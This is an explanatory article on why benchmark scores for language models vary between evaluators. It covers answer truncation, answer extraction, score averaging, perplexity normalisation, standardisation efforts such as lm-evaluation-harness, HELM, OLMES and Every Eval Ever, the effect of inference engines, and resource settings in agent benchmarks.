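Hugging Face tried cutting the saved answers at the first line break instead, and the new DROP scores tracked scores on the other benchmarks well. But this couldn't restore decimals that the models had never finished. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the model had started it correctly. Of the other answers, 40% ended in a number that the code might have cut short. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples, and removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. The harness had these problems even though it followed the official DROP code very closely.

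GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a similar fault. Its stop rule ended the answer at a colon, so a model that began with "Let's work this out:" would have stopped there. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, this unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. A token limit can also lower the score of a model that reasons at length and gives its answer last.

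### Finding the answer in the text

Even when a response is complete, the evaluation code needs a rule for picking out the answer. The early version of Li and colleagues' program looked for verdicts such as "yes" or "safe" only in the first 64 to 96 characters. The corrected version reads the whole response and takes the last explicit answer. A rule that takes the first verdict will score "No, wait, yes" differently from one that takes the last. Biderman and colleagues point out that an extraction pattern can also favor models that write in the expected format, so the score reflects formatting as well as knowledge.

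For programming benchmarks, the evaluation code has to extract a runnable program from the model's output. This step may have contributed to the two 13-point gaps in the *dQwen3.5* check, but other settings differed too. For Dream-7B on HumanEval, the developers let the model write 512 tokens with some randomness, did not cut the text at stop strings, and passed the result through a sanitizer, a program that cleans up generated code. The dQwen3.5 team allowed 1,024 tokens and always took the model's most confident choice. Nobody changed these settings one at a time, so the sanitizer's share of the gap is unknown.

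The other gap, for Dream-Coder-7B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, is even harder to interpret. The published score of 75.9% comes from a 378-problem version without solved examples, while the new code's 62.4% comes from 500 problems with three solved examples. On MBPP+, a version with stricter tests, both teams used 378 problems, and the new code gave the higher score, 65.1% against 61.6%. Much of the 13-point gap on MBPP may therefore come from the choice of problems.

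The results for LLaDA-8B, whose developers used the settings closest to the new ones, are more reassuring. The developers' scores and the new scores agree to within two points on all four benchmarks compared.

### Averaging by subject or by question

After the code marks every answer, it has to combine the marks into one score. Suppose a benchmark has two subjects, and a model gets 40% of 100 questions right in one and 80% of 300 in the other. Averaging by subject gives (40 + 80) / 2 = 60%. Averaging by question gives (40 + 240) / 400 = 70%.

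MMLU's subjects are also of unequal size, so the same choice arises. The official script averages by question. Biderman and colleagues write that averaging by subject changes results by several points, and that researchers often don't report which average they used. Readers can sometimes work it out if the paper lists each subject's score. The two averages differ only to the extent that a model does better or worse on the larger subjects than on the smaller ones, so the gap varies between models.

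Averaging by subject is reasonable for somebody who wants law and astronomy to count equally, but the result isn't comparable with the usual MMLU score. The average can also change between versions of one library. EleutherAI's *Releases*, the harness's change log, lists a correction to how the code weights tasks by the size of their parts.

### Perplexity and what to divide by

Perplexity is a score without questions or answers. It measures how well a model predicts existing text, and lower is better. For a text of *N* tokens,

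$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

When a document is too long for the model's context, the code has to split it. Biderman and colleagues give the example of a 4,500-token document and a model with a 2,048-token context. The simplest method splits the document into separate windows of 2,048, 2,048 and 404 tokens. No text is lost, but the model can't use text from earlier windows, so the first few tokens of each window are very hard to predict. A model with a longer context needs fewer windows and so gets a lower perplexity, even if it predicts no better when given the same context.

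Overlapping windows reduce this advantage. The code moves the window forward by, say, 512 tokens at a time and scores only the new tokens, which have plenty of text before them. With a 2,048-token context, this takes up to four times as many passes through the model. The harness uses separate windows to save computation, so its perplexities aren't directly comparable with those from code that uses overlapping windows.

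The perplexity formula divides the total loss (the sum of the negative log-probabilities) by the number of tokens, but some programs divide by the number of words or bytes. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a project that collects evaluation results in a common format, compared the per-token and per-word versions on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles. From the same total loss, Llama-2-7B gets a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, gets 10.86 per token and 12.29 per word.

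These figures imply that Llama-2's tokenizer produces about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT's only about 1.05. Splitting text more finely spreads the same loss over more tokens, which lowers the perplexity per token. Llama-2 has half of OPT's perplexity per token, but 72% of its perplexity per word. Llama-2 is better by either measure, but part of its lead per token comes from the tokenizer. The harness avoids this by dividing the total loss by the number of words or bytes. It also reports bits per byte, the total loss divided by the number of bytes and by log 2, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte.

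The label matters most in research on compressing models, where perplexity is a common test of how much the compression damaged the model. Batzner and colleagues note that scripts released with two well-known compression methods divide by tokens, while the harness does not. A researcher who measured a compressed Llama-2-7B at 8.8 per word and compared it with the published 5.5 per token would conclude that compression had badly damaged the model, when it might have done no damage.

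## Attempts to standardize evaluation and what they have achieved

Efforts to make scores comparable take three forms. Some groups maintain shared evaluation code so that different teams run the same program. Others prescribe a format for each benchmark, whatever code a team uses. A third set of groups records the settings behind each score, without changing the methods, so that readers can tell which scores are comparable. With all three approaches, the software and hardware that run the model can still change a score by several points.

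### Shared code

Biderman and colleagues describe lm-evaluation-harness as a tool for running any benchmark on any model reproducibly. It doesn't recommend particular benchmarks. Each task has a configuration file with a default prompt and scoring method, and a user can change the prompt by editing one line. If researchers publish this file and the library version, others can run the same task.

To choose the defaults, the maintainers use the first of these rules that applies:

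1. If people who train language models widely agree on a procedure, use it.
2. If the benchmark has a clear official implementation, use that.
3. If people who evaluate models widely agree on a procedure, use it.
4. If several versions are common, pick one of them, preferably one from a paper that introduces a model.

Developers' usual methods therefore take priority over the benchmark's own code. Biderman and colleagues give four reasons. Developers are harder to persuade than evaluators. Many don't release the models they report on, so anyone who wants comparable scores has to copy their methods. They get new models first and tend to notice sooner which methods suit those models. They also have enough influence that many users will follow them anyway.

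Most of these reasons concern which method people will adopt, not which one measures ability best. The same paper describes evaluations as advertisements and objects that developers "grade their own homework", yet the list gives first priority to the developers' choice of method. Requiring wide agreement reduces this problem because one company can't make its preferred prompt the default.

Stanford CRFM created the HELM MMLU leaderboard in 2024 because developers were each using their own method to measure MMLU scores. Google, for example, compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% using a special prompting method with GPT-4's reported 86.4% using ordinary five-shot prompts. With ordinary prompts, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4. For the leaderboard, CRFM ran 25 models on all 57 subjects, gave every model the same five examples for each subject, and published every prompt and response.

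HELM's scores differed from the developers' by up to 5.0 points. All eight models without public weights scored lower than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average, while 16 of the 17 with public weights came within two points. This pattern is consistent with companies choosing prompts that raise their scores, but there are other explanations. Some developers had tested internal versions of their models, and HELM expected a single-letter answer, which not every chat model gives. HELM also couldn't use the same prompt for every model. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until Stanford CRFM added an instruction to give only the letter, and the interface for Claude 2 models rejected the standard prompt.

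### Versions and options

Reproducing a score requires knowing which version of the evaluation library was used, as well as which library. In *The lm-evaluation-harness results are different from the leaderboard results*, jisukim8873 reported scores very different from the Open LLM Leaderboard's on GSM8K and other benchmarks. The user had a different version of the harness. Hugging Face had kept the leaderboard on one version so that all models ran on the same code, while the library kept changing.

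Command options can also change scores. Pretergeek extended the context length of a model called OpenChat-3.5 and reported in *I can't replicate results* that the leaderboard gave the new version about half the original's scores. In Pretergeek's own runs on three benchmarks, the new version scored almost the same as the original. The leaderboard team pointed to Pretergeek's command, which turned on the chat template, which formats the prompt as chat messages, but not the option that presents each solved example as a separate exchange. The leaderboard used either both options or neither. The second option was added to the documentation a few days after Pretergeek first downloaded the code.

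The missing option may not be the whole explanation, because Pretergeek's local scores for the original model matched the leaderboard. An attempt to follow the current instructions ended in a crash, and the thread stops without an answer.

Keeping one version of the evaluation code also preserves its faults. Several models, mostly from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored zero on GSM8K because of the rule that stopped answers at a colon. The same models did well on the harder mathematics test that replaced GSM8K. For the second version of the leaderboard, in 2024, Hugging Face and EleutherAI checked the tasks by hand and wrote separate configuration files for them. They also began work on automatic tests to catch changes in the results, so that the leaderboard could adopt new library features without changing its scores.

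### A fixed format for each benchmark

Shared code makes a method easy to copy but doesn't show that the method is good. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier standards failed to spread partly because nobody justified the choices behind them. They use ARC-Challenge to illustrate how scores conflict. With 25 solved examples, Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which used cloze scoring, and 78.6% in Meta's own report, which used letter scoring. It led Llama 2 13B by less than a point on the leaderboard and by 11 points in Meta's figures.

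OLMES is a set of rules for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The main ones are:

- Prompts use "Question:" and "Answer:", with a few exceptions. A space goes before each option's letter, so that the letter is the same token in the list of options and in the answer.
- Each benchmark has five fixed examples, which the researchers picked by hand so that the correct answers are spread across the letters.
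- Each benchmark has a fixed length normalization for cloze scoring.
- The evaluator runs both cloze and letter scoring and reports the higher result.

To choose the normalizations, Gu and colleagues compared four methods on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They chose mutual-information scoring for ARC-Challenge and two other benchmarks, whose answers often contain unusual phrases, such as "Whirlpool bath" instead of "Bathtub". For five benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, they chose to divide each answer's score by its number of characters. The remaining two, BoolQ and WinoGrande, need no correction, because BoolQ's answers are only "yes" or "no" and the scored text in WinoGrande is the same for both options.

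Compared with these fixed choices, picking the best method for each model afterwards would have raised the average score by at most 1.1 points on any benchmark. On MMLU, mutual-information scoring was best for eight models and dividing by character count was best for seven, but the researchers chose character count because it takes less computation.

The argument for running both formats is that the more informative one changes during training. For OLMo-7B-0424, one of the institute's own models, letter scoring on MMLU stayed at chance level until the model had been trained on about 400 billion tokens. Cloze scoring gave a useful signal by then, but later leveled off while the letter score kept rising. The 15 finished models differed in the same way on ARC-Challenge. The weakest eight scored near chance with letters, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with cloze scoring.

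Running both formats, as OLMES does, takes more compute, and taking the higher of two noisy scores slightly inflates the result when they are close. The final table can also compare one model's cloze score with another's letter score. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 13B gets 67.3% with letters and Llama 2 7B gets 54.2% with cloze scoring, a gap of 13 points. The same gap is 6 points in the leaderboard's cloze scores and 14 in Meta's letter scores. The OLMES gap is reasonable for choosing between the models, since it compares each at its best, but it is a poor measure of how much more science the larger model knows, because part of it comes from that model's ability to use the letters.

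Standards can also conflict. OLMES averages MMLU scores by subject, following Meta, while Biderman and colleagues consider it correct to average by question. They say the choice changes scores by several points, but Gu and colleagues found that it usually makes little difference. OLMES covers only multiple-choice questions and was designed for base models, so it has no rules for extracting an answer from text the model writes.

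### Tuning to the format

When an evaluation format is public, developers can tune their models to it. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the Open LLM Leaderboard's format, down to the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness. This can raise a score without improving the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. The OLMES rule of keeping the higher score protects models that can't answer with letters, but developers still have an incentive to tune for the format because a model that learns to answer this way can gain many points, as the results for Llama 3 70B suggest.

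Another approach is to run many prompts and report the spread of scores. Researchers in BigScience, an open collaboration on language models, did this with tools that the harness now includes. This makes tuning a model to one prompt less useful, but ten prompts take about ten times as much computation. A public leaderboard with several thousand models to test would struggle to pay for that.

The Open LLM Leaderboard evaluated more than 7,500 models in its first year. In March 2025, burtenshaw wrote on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard had been "retired", welcomed the end of reliance on one company, and recommended several community leaderboards. Those rank models by human votes or test other things, such as image understanding and agents. One commenter complained that independent developers no longer had a place to compare their models with everyone else's.

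### Recording the settings

Every Eval Ever, the project that compared perplexity formulas, doesn't tell anybody how to run a benchmark. It defines a common file format for results. Each record can hold the following:

- who ran the evaluation and where the result came from;
- the model and how the evaluator accessed it;
- settings such as temperature and maximum answer length;
- the score, what it measures and whether higher is better;
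- the individual prompts, responses and marks.

Converters translate the logs of lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect into this format. By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. When results conflict, as they do for LLaMA-65B on MMLU, Batzner and colleagues keep both results, along with information that makes the discrepancy visible.

The project accepts incomplete records because a strict rule would exclude many existing results. When 31 source formats are weighted equally, only 23% of rows give the temperature and 23% give the maximum answer length. The service that ran the model appears in 27% of rows under this weighting, but in only 2% when every row counts equally, presumably because some of the largest sources omit it. According to Batzner and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act requires reproducible risk assessments, but current reporting is not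 standardized enough to support them.

Individual responses can reveal problems that an average score hides. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results question by question with HELM's published ones. For one benchmark, on matching product listings, the two runs had no questions in common. Both runs used the same HELM recipe, but a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows, so the recipe picked different examples.

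On a test of synthetic reasoning, HELM's saved responses for the Pythia model were empty and scored zero. The rerun produced text but still scored low. Someone who saw only the two averages might have concluded that Pythia was bad at the task. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the individual scores matched between the two runs, which is consistent with random sampling. Some smaller differences remain unexplained because details of how the original model was run are sometimes missing from the records.

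### The software that runs the model

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five models on four benchmarks with Hugging Face's transformers library and five other inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text. They kept the prompts, numerical precision and hardware the same, and had every engine always pick the most likely next token.

The largest gap was on GSM8K, where a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model scored 78.5% with transformers and 61.9% with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Two of Ollama's defaults largely caused the gap. It added a start-of-text marker to the prompt even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and it penalized repeated tokens, which interferes with step-by-step reasoning.

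Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.9 points on the same benchmark with Ollama. Removing the extra marker raised its score by 8.3 points and turning off the penalty raised it by 1.7, which together would account for the whole loss. A doubled marker can evidently lower scores a lot when the model writes its answer, although Li and colleagues had considered it harmless for ranking fixed answers.

Other differences are harder to remove. Engines add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. This can change one token, and the rest of the text may then differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing just the attention routine, one component of a single engine, altered the text on 39% to 55% of prompts.

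Different text often leads to the same answer, though. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model's scores with transformers and three of the other engines were within 0.3 points of each other. Gaps were often larger on GPQA-Diamond, but with 198 questions, a 3.5-point change is only seven answers. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the models ranked in the same order as with transformers. Most of the models were far apart in ability, so this doesn't show that models of similar ability would keep their order.

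Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, estimated how much matching the settings reduces variation between software packages. They ran three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on six benchmarks, using five packages. With matched settings and no random sampling, the variance between packages was about 39% of its level under each package's own defaults. By default, for example, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens, while Ollama had no limit.

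The effect depended heavily on the model. Switching from the basic Hugging Face code to Ollama changed Llama's scores by 5.5 points on average but Gemma's by only 1.0. LangChain ran the same model through the same engine but still changed Llama's scores by 4.9 points because it handled the prompt differently. The sizes of these changes may differ for larger models, but Pape and colleagues found gaps in models of up to 30 billion parameters.

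Readers often can't check which engine a paper used. Pape and colleagues used a language model to search conference papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 9,018 that ran language models locally. Of the 2,257 that offered no code, 36% named the engine. Among 5,638 GitHub repositories that contained code, 1,778 did not list the software needed to run it.

### Computing resources in agent tests

When a model works as an agent, the computer it works on can affect its score. Terminal-Bench gives models tasks to complete through a computer's command line. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same model, tasks and evaluation code. The strictest setting stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, and the loosest had no limit. The success rate was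 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

Increasing resources up to about three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate didn't change significantly, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The agents could use approaches that needed more memory. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python packages. Under strict limits, this used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

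The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher limit at which a task is stopped. It advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points on agent leaderboards until developers document and match their setups.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and gave every task a time limit of eight hours. Leading models now rarely run out of time. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of the 19 agents tested.

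Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show how each change affects old results. If the first number changes, evaluators have to run the agents again, for example because the tasks or resources changed. If the second changes, they can keep the agents' saved work but have to regrade it. If only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.
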